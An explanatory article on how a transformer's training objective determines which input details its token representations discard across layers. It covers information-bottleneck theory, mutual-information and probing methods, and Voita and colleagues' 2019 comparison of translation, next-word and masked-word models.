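# Compression and prediction in token representations: how the training objective decides what a network forgets about its input

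## Tokens, layers and training objectives

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. The network consists of a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector. The vector for one token position at one layer is called a token representation, or hidden state. It starts as little more than a record of which token is at that position, and by the top layer it has to provide what the network needs to produce its output.

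*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) proposes that, as a token representation passes through the network's layers, it first loses details of its input while taking in context, and then changes into a form suited to predicting the output. The details it loses depend on the training objective, which is the quantity that training optimises.

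### How a layer updates a vector

The network first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google model that has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and splits "playing" into "play" and "ing". For each token, the network looks up a learned vector, the embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the position. In the sentence "my dog is hairy", the starting vector at the third position therefore encodes both the word "is" and the fact that it comes third. The token identity is the vocabulary item at a given position, in this case "is".

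Each layer then makes two updates. One is attention, the only step that moves information between positions. The network multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "is", it takes the dot product of the query at "is" with the key at each position in view, divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key, and turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The update is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. If the weights were 0.2 on "my", 0.6 on "dog" and 0.2 on "is", most of what arrived at the third position would come from "dog". The original model runs eight of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel in every layer.

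The other update is a feed-forward step, which works on each position separately. In the original base model, each vector has 512 entries. The step expands it to 2,048 entries, sets the negative ones to zero and maps the result back to 512.

Neither step overwrites the vector. The network adds the output of each step to what was already there, so the vector is a running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and describe it as the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. (Real networks also rescale the numbers along the way, which their account mostly sets aside.)

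Because each layer adds its output to the vector, information that one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads remove information by reading a component of the vector and writing its negative. They tentatively attribute this to a shortage of room, since halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain roughly 100 times as many neurons as the vector has dimensions. If the word "is" becomes harder to read at a higher layer, then either some step has cancelled it or later additions have obscured it.

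After a few layers, the vector at "is" also contains information from "my" and "dog". Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers, and so no attention, can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Attention lets one vector represent everything before it. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this is why it makes sense to score candidate next tokens from the vector at the last position alone.

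### Three objectives, one sentence

The same stack of layers can serve different tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the prediction head, the last step, which turns vectors into outputs. The input and the range of positions each vector may attend to also differ between tasks.

A next-token model predicts the token that follows each position, and each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and training lowers the average of this loss. In "my dog is", the vector at "is" must yield a high probability for "hairy" and other plausible continuations such as "asleep". Knowing that the subject is a dog and that a form of "to be" has just appeared helps with this prediction, but whether the verb was "is" or "was" hardly changes it.

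A masked model uses the context on both sides of a position to restore tokens that the training procedure has hidden or replaced. Without this step, the word to predict would be visible in the input. Devlin and colleagues select 15% of the tokens at random as targets. They replace 80% of these with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leave 10% unchanged. The loss covers only the selected positions.

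Suppose the procedure selects the third position in "my dog is hairy", so the target is "is". Most of the time, a mask symbol replaces the word. The starting vector then contains nothing about "is", and the model has to predict it from context. One time in ten, a random word replaces it, giving, for example, "my dog apple hairy". The vector then starts out as "apple" and must end up as "is", so the model has to forget the input at that position. One time in ten, the sentence is left intact and the vector only has to preserve the original word. Nothing in the input distinguishes an intact word from a random replacement, so, Devlin and colleagues argue, the model has to keep a contextual representation of every token.

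Sources disagree about how much the 10% of untouched tokens matters. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls them crucial because they encourage the vector to preserve the original word. *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (2022) found that using the mask symbol alone worked better on all but one of its tests. However, those tests retrained the whole model for each task, which lets the vectors adjust. When Devlin and colleagues instead fed frozen vectors to a system that finds names in text, using the mask symbol alone lowered the score from 94.9 to 94.0. The recipe therefore seems to slightly affect what the vectors hold.

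In translation, the network has an encoder that reads the source sentence with attention in both directions and a decoder that writes the target sentence one word at a time. At each step the decoder attends to the encoder's top-layer vectors and to the words it has already written. For the input "my dog is hairy", the target might be the German "mein Hund ist haarig". The encoder's vector at "is" has to supply what the decoder needs to write the verb, rather than predict an output word directly. This includes the difference between "is" and "was", which determines whether the decoder should write "ist" or "war".

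### Two jobs for one vector

In a next-token model, the vector at "is" may need to keep the tense because the sentence may continue, as in "my dog is hairy and he...". Later positions need the tense, and attention to earlier vectors is one way to get it. Voita and colleagues therefore distinguish two roles of a token representation. It helps to predict the output at its own position, and it preserves information that the network uses to build the representations of other tokens.

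Both roles are visible in the training signal. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, split the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights, according to where the loss arises. Leaving out the averaging, position i contributes

∇ᵢℓᵢ + Σⱼ₍ⱼ>ᵢ₎ ∇ᵢℓⱼ

where ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, and ∇ᵢ counts only the effect of the weights as the network uses them at position i. The left-hand term improves the position's own prediction. The sum improves the predictions at all later positions.

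In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model so that each position was adjusted only to reduce its own prediction loss, with no credit for helping later positions. Later positions could still read its vectors. The loss rose from 3.28 with ordinary training to 3.40. When each position could use only its own token, the loss was 5.33. These results suggest that predictions in a model of this size depend heavily on information from earlier positions, but that most of this information is a by-product of those positions' own predictions. Wu and colleagues also found that computing information specifically for later tokens matters more in larger models, which they tested up to 2.8 billion parameters.

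Prediction and memory also interfere with each other to some extent. Monea and colleagues built a transformer with an extra slot after every token, which makes the prediction while the token's own vectors serve as the lasting memory for later positions. This lowered the loss at all five sizes they tried, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion. But much of the gain comes from the extra computation. Compared with a control model that had the same extra slots but didn't separate prediction from memory, the advantage was about 0.02 at every size.

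The balance between making a position's own prediction and supplying information to other positions shifts with depth. Other positions can use a vector only through attention in the next layer. In a next-token model, the top layer's output goes straight to the prediction head and no other position attends to it, so a vector there can most safely drop what its own prediction does not need. In a translation encoder, by contrast, the top-layer vectors serve only as input to the decoder.

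### Entropy, mutual information and probes

Saying that a vector "loses" the tense requires a measure of information. Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average uncertainty about a variable in bits. If a position holds "is", "are", "was" or "were" with equal probability, the entropy of the token identity is 2 bits.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z), where H(X) is the initial uncertainty about X and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty left once Z is known. If the vector encodes whether the verb is past or present but not whether it is singular or plural, 1 of the initial 2 bits of uncertainty remains, so the mutual information between word and vector is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

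A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from frozen representations. If the vectors reveal only the tense, the best possible probe would identify the right verb 50% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Mutual information measures all the information in the vector, however hard it is to extract. A probe detects only usable information, which is the information its type of model can extract. The network's prediction head has the same limit. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) divides a model's avoidable loss into loss from information missing from the representation and loss from the head's errors in using the information that is there.

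Probes can also err in the other direction, by learning to compute a property that the vector does not hold. Wu and colleagues avoided this with an artificial task on random numbers, in which the sine of ten times the number at one position was useful only for answers at later positions. A number and that sine have practically no linear relation, so a linear probe could not compute the sine from the number alone. The probe still recovered the sine from the vector after the first layer, which showed that the transformer had computed it there solely for use at later positions.

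The information measured at a single position can rise again after falling. A whole layer cannot recover input information that the layer below has lost, because that layer is its only input. Voita and colleagues note that a single position can regain lost information, because attention may bring it back from neighbouring positions. A masked model that turns "apple" into "is" depends on this transfer from its neighbours.

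### The hypothesis in three claims

The proposal of Voita and colleagues combines three claims, and the evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

1. Input details fade with depth. It becomes harder to read the token identity, the position and similar facts off the vector at higher layers than at lower ones.
2. Prediction builds up later. Information about the target accumulates towards the top of the stack, after the vector has taken in context.
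3. The objective decides what fades. If researchers keep the architecture and the text the same and change only the objective, the network drops different details.

Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true. Fading and prediction might happen at the same time from the first layer, rather than one after the other. Or the same details might fade under every objective, which would make the architecture the more likely cause. The reasoning behind the third claim comes from the information bottleneck, a theory about compressing an input while keeping what it reveals about a target. Here, "fade" and "forget" mean that the input becomes harder to read from a representation, though it may still be recoverable.

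All three claims are about depth in a trained network. The weights stay fixed while one sentence passes up through the layers, and the comparison is between, say, layer 2 and layer 5. During training, the weights change, and the comparison is between layer 5 early on and the same layer a million steps later. Here, a stage is a range of layers that does one kind of work, and a training phase is a period of training. The literature does not always make this distinction, and Voita and colleagues sometimes write "phases" for ranges of layers. The amount of information about the input can also change in opposite directions over training and over depth. Every layer might hold more about its input at the end of training than at the start, while the upper layers still hold less than the lower ones.

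## Why the training objective should decide what is kept

The idea that the training objective decides which details a network discards comes from a theory of data compression. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) looked for a way to shorten a signal while keeping what is relevant in it. They argued that a detail is relevant only with respect to another variable that one wants to predict. In speech, that variable might be the words or the speaker's identity. A transcript is far shorter than the sound wave and preserves the words, but it is of little use for recognising the speaker.

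### The information bottleneck

Let X be the input, Y the target and T the representation, which the system computes from X without seeing Y. The information bottleneck method chooses the T that minimises

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

The first term, I(X;T), is the number of bits the representation holds about the input, and the objective penalizes it. I(T;Y) is the number of bits the representation provides about the target, and because of the minus sign, increasing it lowers the objective. The weight β, which is zero or greater, sets how many extra bits about the input are acceptable in exchange for one more bit about the target. When β is 0, only the first term matters, and the best representation maps every input to the same point. As β increases, the best representation can keep finer distinctions between inputs, as long as they help to predict the target.

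The method allows the assignment of inputs to representations to be partly random. Tishby and colleagues showed that the best assignment gives input x the representation t with probability

p(t|x) = p(t) · exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the prediction of Y gets worse when one knows only t instead of x. It is zero when both lead to the same prediction. Each input therefore goes mainly to representations that predict nearly the same thing as the input itself. If two inputs lead to identical predictions, the formula treats them identically, however different they are in other respects.

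Chedid applies this to next-token prediction, where the input is the whole text so far. A summary of the text is "predictively sufficient" if the full text would not improve the prediction of the next token. For example, suppose someone picks one of two biased coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands on A 80% of the time and the other 20%. After AAB, ABA or BAA, the chance that the next toss is A is 68%. The prediction depends only on the number of As minus the number of Bs, so a summary can drop the order.

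A complete copy of the input is also sufficient. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023) explains that statisticians therefore look for a minimal sufficient statistic, which groups the inputs as coarsely as possible without losing any information about the target. The information bottleneck relaxes this requirement by allowing a small loss of information about the target if the representation can then discard enough information about the input.

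### Four words and two targets

Suppose the input is "is", "are", "was" or "were", each with probability 1/4, so it carries 2 bits. Suppose the target depends only on the verb's number (singular or plural), which is 1 bit. A representation could keep the exact word, only its number, only its tense, or nothing. The table gives each option's score for this target and for a second target, the word itself. Lower scores are better.

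| What T keeps | I(X;T) | I(T;Y), target is number | Score | I(T;Y), target is the word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact word | 2 | 1 | 2 − β | 2 | 2 − 2β |
| Number only | 1 | 1 | 1 − β | 1 | 1 − β |
| Tense only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the target is number, keeping only the number is always 1 bit better than keeping the exact word, because the tense takes 1 bit to store and doesn't help the prediction. Keeping only the number is also better than keeping nothing once β exceeds 1.

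When the target is the word itself, the tense becomes as useful as the number. Keeping the exact word then has the lowest score for any β above 1. At β = 3, it scores −4, while keeping only the number scores −2. The input and the four possible representations are the same as before, and only the target has changed.

Voita and colleagues apply this reasoning to three training objectives. Y is the following word in a next-token model, the original word in a masked model and the whole target sentence in translation. The tense of "is" may matter little for predicting the following word, but it matters for restoring or translating "is" itself. They therefore expected the three models to show different patterns of information across their layers.

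The four-word example is unusually clear-cut, because the input fully determines the target. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, proved that in all such cases a single solution is optimal for every β above 1. It keeps exactly the information that determines the target. (They attach β to the other term, so in their notation the range is 0 to 1, as it also is in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019), which restates the result as a theorem.)

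In real text, the preceding words seldom determine the next one, so the value of β matters more. Chedid gives an example with two equally likely contexts and two possible next tokens. The first token follows one context 90% of the time and the other context 10% of the time. Merging the contexts saves 1 bit about the input but loses 0.53 bits about the next token. If the only options are to merge them or keep them apart, merging is better when β is below about 1.9. If the probabilities were 55% and 45%, merging would lose only 0.007 bits and would be better for β up to about 140. The theory therefore predicts a gradual effect, in which the details that contribute least to the prediction are discarded first.

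### Layers as successive compressions

The original method concerns a single representation. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) extends it to networks with many layers, with a focus on tasks such as sorting images into a few categories, where most of the information in the pixels is irrelevant to the answer. Each layer receives only the output of the layer below. Tishby and Zaslavsky propose that each layer should ideally keep as much information as possible about the target while taking as little as possible from the layer below. In their account, moving up through the layers is like gradually lowering β, so higher layers hold shorter and more selective descriptions of the input.

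Tishby and Zaslavsky also gave a reason why compression would be useful. A network has to estimate how its representations relate to the target from a limited number of examples, n. If the representation can take K different values, the possible error in the estimated I(T;Y) grows in proportion to K/√n. A representation that distinguishes fewer inputs therefore gives a more reliable estimate. This argument describes what a good network would do. They wrote that there was no reason to believe existing training methods would reach the optimum, although they expected trained layers to move in that direction.

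A mathematical rule called the data processing inequality limits what the layers can do. If each layer's output, T₁, T₂ and so on, depends only on the output of the layer below, then

I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ I(X;T₃) ≥ …

and the same holds for information about Y. To see why, suppose that layer 1 produces exactly the same vectors for "my dog is hairy" and "my dog was hairy". Layer 2 then receives the same numbers in both cases and has to produce the same result. No later computation can tell the two sentences apart.

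In a transformer, the rule holds if T stands for all the vectors in a layer taken together. It holds even though each layer adds to the vectors it receives, because the next layer receives only the sum. Kolchinsky and colleagues likewise point out that in networks whose connections skip layers, the inequality applies to any group of neurons through which all the information has to pass.

The inequality also limits the trade-off between compression and prediction across layers. Kolchinsky and colleagues showed that if a classifier makes no errors, every layer must contain all the information about the target, because later layers can't recover what an earlier one has lost. The layers can differ only in how much irrelevant information they keep. In the four-word example with number as the target, every layer of a perfect classifier would contain the number, and later layers could discard only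 the tense.

### Why one position can lose and regain information

This rule does not apply to the vector at a single position, because attention brings in information from other positions. In the notation of *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), attention in a next-token model changes the vector xᵢ at position i to xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ), which also depends on all the earlier vectors. In a masked model, the new vector depends on the later ones too.

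Suppose a masked model processes "my dog is hairy", where the present and past tense were equally likely. In layer 1, the position of "hairy" attends to "is" and copies its tense. In layer 2, the position of "is" drops the tense. In layer 3, that position attends to "hairy" and gets the tense back. The information about tense at the position of "is" goes from 1 bit to 0 and back to 1, while the positions in each layer together hold 1 bit throughout.

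The same sequence of events is impossible in a next-token model, because the position of "is" cannot attend to "hairy". It can attend to "my" and "dog", but those vectors contain no information from the word "is". They can help restore the number, since a singular subject takes a singular verb, but not the tense. More generally, a position in a next-token model can regain a lost detail of its own word only to the extent that the preceding text implies it. A rise in information about the input word at higher layers is therefore much easier to explain in a masked model than in a next-token model.

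An attention head reads the vectors that enter its own layer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the head therefore can't use information that another position computes only at a higher layer. For the tense to return in layer 3, the vector at the position of "hairy" must still contain it after layer 2.

### What the theory does not establish

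The bottleneck objective has a prediction term, I(T;Y), and a compression penalty, I(X;T), but ordinary training uses only the prediction term. Networks usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, their average prediction loss, and Kolchinsky and colleagues show that this amounts to raising a lower bound on I(T;Y).

In the four-word example, this removes the reason to forget the tense. When the target is grammatical number, a representation of the exact word and a representation of the number alone both provide 1 bit about the target, so both allow the same loss. The objective then determines which details the network must keep, but does not directly reward dropping the others.

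Kolchinsky and colleagues tested the penalty on I(X;T) in a network that classifies images of handwritten digits through a noisy hidden layer of two units. When they trained the network on the ordinary loss alone, this layer held about 11.5 bits of information about the image, although identifying the digit takes only about 3.3. With a moderate penalty, the layer's activity formed ten compact clusters, one for each digit, and the excess information almost disappeared. With a strong penalty, all the activity collapsed into one cluster.

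A training method called the variational information bottleneck uses a similar penalty. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, describe a version that represents each digit image by a noisy point in two dimensions. At a moderate penalty, it misclassified 3.44% of test images, even though the noise made it hard to tell which image of a given digit had produced a point. These experiments show that networks can discard irrelevant details with little loss of accuracy when training rewards them for it. Language models normally train without such a penalty, so the experiments do not show that they do the same.

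Compression might still arise indirectly, for example because a vector has limited capacity. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training produces it. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) is among the works that report it in language models. Researchers also disagree about whether I(X;T) is meaningful in a network without noise, where it can be constant or infinite.

Another difficulty is that the theory assumes one representation and one target, whereas a token's vector also supplies information to other positions. An artificial number task from Wu and colleagues shows how strongly this second role can affect what the vector stores. The correct answer at each position was usually the current number, but with probability p it was the sum of the sines that the network could have computed at the ten preceding positions. When p was 1%, there was a 90% chance that no later answer would need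 a given sine. The network still stored the sines, and its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. When training gave no credit for helping later positions, the loss was 1.10.

Wu and colleagues also examined the vectors after the last layer, where no other position could use them. In a model trained with p at 30%, each vector still contained its own sine and many of the earlier numbers, left over from lower layers. Only the prediction head filtered them out. This fits the absence of a penalty for keeping details that the head could filter out.

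How much a vector must hold for later positions depends on the text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information the hidden states of a prompt contain about the states from which a model later produces each word of its answer. In a task based on a formal grammar, this information fell off quickly after the first few tokens, while in another task it stayed high or increased further ahead. A detail that looks irrelevant to the next word may therefore be needed in only some kinds of text.

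It is also unclear what Y should be for a general-purpose model. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models images containing several objects and asked for a one-word answer to whether a particular object was present. If Y were just that answer, an ideal bottleneck would discard the number of other objects. Yet in one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, a linear probe on the best layer estimated this number with an average error of 0.60, compared with 2.00 for the baseline.

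The top-layer vector also contained information about the number of objects, even if the first probe worked best on a lower layer. The researchers trained a second probe on the model's final scores for the 500 to 600 highest-scoring candidate tokens, and its average error was 0.84. The model computes these scores from the top-layer vector, so by the data processing inequality they can't contain more information about the number of objects than the vector does.

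Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest two reasons why such details survive. The running sum tends to preserve whatever earlier layers have added to it, and a general-purpose model has to handle follow-up questions and other tasks that aren't known in advance. The model was trained to predict the next token in an enormous variety of texts, and the number of objects in a picture would have mattered in some of them. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun likewise consider the role of the information bottleneck unclear in self-supervised learning, where the training targets come from the data itself, as in next-token and masked models.

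## The 2019 comparison of translation, next-word and masked-word models

Voita and colleagues tested their hypothesis by training the same network design on three objectives. They then estimated, at each layer, how much information each vector contained about the word at its position.

### One design, three objectives

The models followed the base version of the original transformer, with six layers, 512-entry vectors and eight attention heads per layer. For translation, the researchers trained a full encoder and decoder, then studied only the encoder. The next-token and masked models used the encoder's stack of layers alone. All three models had the same vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and the same initial weights.

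The text came from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. In the main experiments, the translation model was trained on 5.8 million English sentences paired with German ones, and the other two models were trained on only the English sentences. The researchers repeated the experiments with different amounts of text, up to 38 million English–French pairs, and with different initial weights, and report the same findings each time.

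The models still differed in more than their objective. The masked model trained for a million steps, whereas the others trained until they stopped improving, and the next-token model had less context. Comparing the translation encoder with the masked model is therefore a better test of the objective's effect, because both process the whole sentence.

### Estimating the information in a vector

Computing the mutual information between words and vectors requires counting how often each word occurs with each vector. But two vectors of 512 real numbers are practically never identical, so every count would be 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), avoided this by dividing each neuron's output range into 30 intervals and treating vectors as equal if their corresponding entries fell into the same intervals. Their layers had at most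 12 neurons, but with 512 entries there would be 30⁵¹² combinations of intervals, and nearly every vector would still be unique.

Voita and colleagues grouped whole vectors instead, adapting a step from *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018), which clusters images in order to compare real and generated ones. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took the 1,000 most frequent tokens, gathered 5 million occurrences of them, and recorded the vector for each occurrence at every layer of each model.
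2. At each layer, they sorted the vectors into 10,000 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby vectors together.
3. They replaced each vector with the number of its cluster.
4. They estimated the mutual information between the word and the cluster number.

An average cluster holds 500 vectors. If half of them come from "is" and half from "was", 1 bit of uncertainty about the word remains. Averaging this uncertainty over all the clusters, weighted by size, gives H(X|Z), which the researchers could subtract from the entropy of the words. With 1,000 words, that entropy is at most about 10 bits.

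By this measure, a network forgets a word when the word's vectors end up among those of other words, even if the word can still be recovered from them. Suppose one entry of the vector were always 0.1 for "is" and −0.1 for "was", while the other 511 entries varied far more with the context. The clusters would mix the two words, but a linear probe could separate them perfectly by reading that one entry. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) raises a related problem with the earlier interval method. When the true mutual information is constant, as it can be in a network without noise, any change in the estimate reflects how the vectors lie relative to the intervals.

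The estimate is also biased upward, because there are 10 million possible pairs of a word and a cluster but only 5 million occurrences, and sparse counts make words and clusters look more closely related than they are. Voita and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Paninski (2003), and treat the estimate as a first step that other methods need to confirm. The bias is unlikely to have produced their main result. It grows with the number of distinct pairs that occur, so it is probably largest in the layers that mix words most, where it would make any fall in information look smaller.

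### What each model lost and gained

In the next-token model, information about the input word fell steadily from the bottom layer to the top, while information about the next word rose. Information about the input word also fell in the translation encoder, but much less sharply. Voita and colleagues had expected this, because the decoder is likely to need the exact word.

In the masked model, information about the input word fell at first, as in the other models, but then recovered in the top two layers. The researchers call the first stage context encoding and the second token reconstruction.

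For this measurement, the masked model received ordinary sentences with nothing hidden. The input word was also the correct output, so the recovery could mean either that the model was restoring its input or that it was predicting its target. A further test separated the two by altering the sentences as in training and measuring only the positions where a random word had replaced the original. In "my dog apple hairy", for example, where "apple" has replaced "is", information about each of the two words is measured separately. Towards the top layers, information about the random word fell and information about the original word rose. The top layers thus move towards the word that belongs in the sentence, which is usually the word already there.

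The translation encoder has no output word to compare with, so the evidence that information about the target builds up later comes only from the next-word and masked-word models. The loss of information about the input and the growth of the prediction were easier to tell apart in the masked-word model than in the next-word model, where both happened over much the same layers.

A later experiment suggests that the recovery depends on a small part of the masked objective, which is predicting tokens that were left unchanged. *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* repeated the mutual-information analysis on masked models with 24 layers and 354 million parameters, and varied how training altered the text. All the models lost information about the input word at first. A model trained to predict only masked tokens never regained it, but a model also trained to predict an extra 5% of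 tokens that were left unchanged regained it in the last few layers. Replacing some words with random ones made the model lose the information faster.

Both effects make sense. A model trained only on mask symbols never has to output a word it can see, so training doesn't reward it for keeping that word in its top layer. When the input often contains random words, relying on it less can improve the model's predictions. In Voita and colleagues' training setup, unchanged targets made up only 1.5% of all tokens (10% of the selected 15%). Since the architecture and text stayed the same, these effects are stronger evidence for the role of the objective than the comparison of three quite different tasks.

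### How much the vectors change between layers

Because the mutual-information estimate has weaknesses, Voita and colleagues turned to canonical correlation analysis, a standard method for comparing two sets of measurements of the same items. Here the items are more than 100,000 tokens, and the two sets might be their vectors at layers 2 and 3. The method finds a weighted sum of the layer 2 vector's entries and another of the layer 3 vector's entries that correlate as strongly as possible across the tokens. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and combines the correlations into a score between 0 and 1.

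The researchers used a version of canonical correlation analysis that gives more weight to the directions that matter most in the vectors. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) developed it in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) shows that this version is closely related to linear regression, in which one set of vectors predicts the other. A score of 1 means that each set is a linear transformation of the other. The method therefore ignores rotation and stretching of the vectors, although stretching could alter the clusters. It also measures how much the vectors have changed without identifying what changed.

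When Voita and colleagues compared whole models, those trained on different objectives differed much more than two models with the same objective and different initial weights. The translation encoder and the masked model were closer to each other than either was to the next-token model. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Both models see the whole sentence, and both objectives involve the current word, which the translation model translates and the masked model restores. This comparison can't show which reason matters more.

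The study also compared neighbouring layers within each model. In the translation encoder, the change from one layer to the next shrank steadily from bottom to top. The other two models did not show this decline, which fits the idea that these models first take in context and later rework their vectors to make a prediction. But a large change between layers could come from adding information as well as from discarding it.

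Similar measurements on speech models support the link with the training objective. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021) studied wav2vec 2.0, which is trained to pick out the correct version of a masked stretch of sound from among wrong ones. Through the layers, its vectors moved away from the input features and then back towards them, although the last two layers did not follow this trend. In *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (2022), this return was strongest in models trained to recover the input features in some form, and weaker in models trained to predict the output of an intermediate layer. The vectors changed little from layer to layer in a model with random weights, so the pattern does not come from the architecture alone.

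### Rare and frequent words

The same tool showed that frequent words changed more than rare ones at every layer of the translation encoder and the next-token model. In the next-token model, the gap narrowed towards the top. Voita and colleagues speculate that the upper layers are mainly predicting the next word, so the current word's frequency matters less. In the masked model, the upper layers changed rare words more than frequent ones, apparently because turning a vector that has become generic back into a specific word takes a larger change when that word is rare.

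The researchers measured a word's influence on the others by running a sentence normally up to a given layer, then stopping all other positions from attending to that word in that layer. In "my dog is hairy", they might block attention to "dog" and see how far the vectors at "my", "is" and "hairy" moved from their usual values. Rare words generally had more influence than frequent ones. This effect was extreme in the first layer of the translation encoder and in every layer of the next-token model, but it did not appear in the lower layers of the masked model.

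Voita and colleagues suspected that masked training teaches a model to check a word against its context before relying on it, since the word may be a random replacement. To test this, they trained new translation and next-token models with 10% of the input words replaced at random, and the extreme influence of rare words disappeared. An earlier study by Voita and other colleagues had found that translation models have one first-layer attention head that tends to point to the rarest words in a sentence. Given the new result, Voita and colleagues think this head is probably a sign of overfitting to the training text.

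This experiment changed one feature of training and produced the predicted effect, so it is good evidence that corrupting the input changes how information flows between positions. It did not measure whether corruption also changes how quickly the network loses information about a word's identity.

The mutual-information estimate used only frequent words, 1,000 tokens that make up about 3% of the vocabulary. The frequency results are a reason for caution about this, because if rare words change less in a next-token model, they may also keep their identity for longer.

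### What nearby vectors have in common

Voita and colleagues also tested which vectors lie close together. They chose 100 words at random from the 5,000 most frequent and gathered 1,000 occurrences of each. For each occurrence, they found the nearest vectors in the same layer and checked how many shared a given property with it.

To test whether each layer preserved a word's identity, the researchers mixed 1,000 occurrences of a chosen word with a total of 9,000 occurrences of the ten words with the most similar embeddings. If a layer had lost the distinction completely, about 10% of a vector's neighbours would come from the same word. For all three models, the resulting curves closely resembled the mutual-information curves, which helps to rule out the number of clusters or the sparse counts as the cause of their shape. However, both methods depend on distance, so both would miss a distinction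 that the network stores in a direction with little variation.

The researchers also drew two-dimensional maps of the vectors for "is", "are", "was" and "were". In the next-token model and the translation encoder, the four verbs became mixed in higher layers. In the masked model, the vectors at masked positions started as a separate group, and towards the top layers the vectors became grouped by verb. The mixing in the translation encoder is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the decoder needs the tense to produce "ist" or "war". The tense may still be encoded in a direction that a two-dimensional map does not show.

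For each occurrence, the researchers measured how far its position was from the positions of its five nearest neighbours. This distance grew more in the next-token and masked models than in the translation encoder, where the occurrences of "it" were still visibly ordered by position at the top layer. The masked model therefore regained information about the input word while it continued to lose information about position. This is what one would expect if the objective determines which details matter, since a correct translation depends on word order and the masked model's target is a single word.

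In higher layers of the next-token model, nearby vectors were less likely to have the same preceding word and more likely to have the same following word. In the masked model, the importance of the neighbouring words increased up to the second layer and then declined.

The last test, on syntax, used supertags from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), which describe how a word combines with the words around it. In "my dog chased a cat", the tag for "chased" is (S\NP)/NP. The "/NP" means the verb needs a noun phrase on its right, and the "\NP" means it needs one on its left. With both, it forms a sentence, S. A tag can therefore be split into a part about the preceding words and a part about the following ones.

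In the next-token model, the vectors first came to reflect the left part of the tag more strongly, then lost it in the higher layers while the right part became more important. The model can't see the words on the right, so the growing importance of the right part must reflect a prediction about them. The starting vector doesn't contain the syntax of the preceding words, so the lower layers had to work out the left part before the upper layers dropped it. The network therefore forgets its own intermediate results as well as its input, which the identity test can't show. In the masked model, the importance of the whole tag also declined in the higher layers.

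### Two earlier findings

Voita and colleagues argue that their account explains two 2018 results that had seemed like isolated observations. Both concern LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word and updates a running state after each word.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained two-layer LSTMs on the same text with four objectives: translating a sentence, predicting words, predicting neighbouring sentences, and reproducing the input. They froze the networks and trained classifiers to identify a word, out of about 1,000 possibilities, from the state at a different position. In "I love NLP", for example, a classifier had to name "I" from the state at "NLP". The classifiers did better on a network with random weights than on any of the trained ones.

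Zhang and Bowman used this result to explain why random networks also did well at tagging words with their part of speech. With all the labelled data, a classifier on the first layer of a random network was right about 94% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the model trained on the largest dataset to predict words in both directions. With 1% of the labelled data, the random network scored 74.5% and the trained one 94.8%. Giving each word its most common tag would have scored 81.8%. The random network evidently preserved information about the surrounding words, and a classifier with enough examples could memorise which combinations went with which tag. The trained network represented grammatical information in a form that a classifier could learn to use from far fewer examples.

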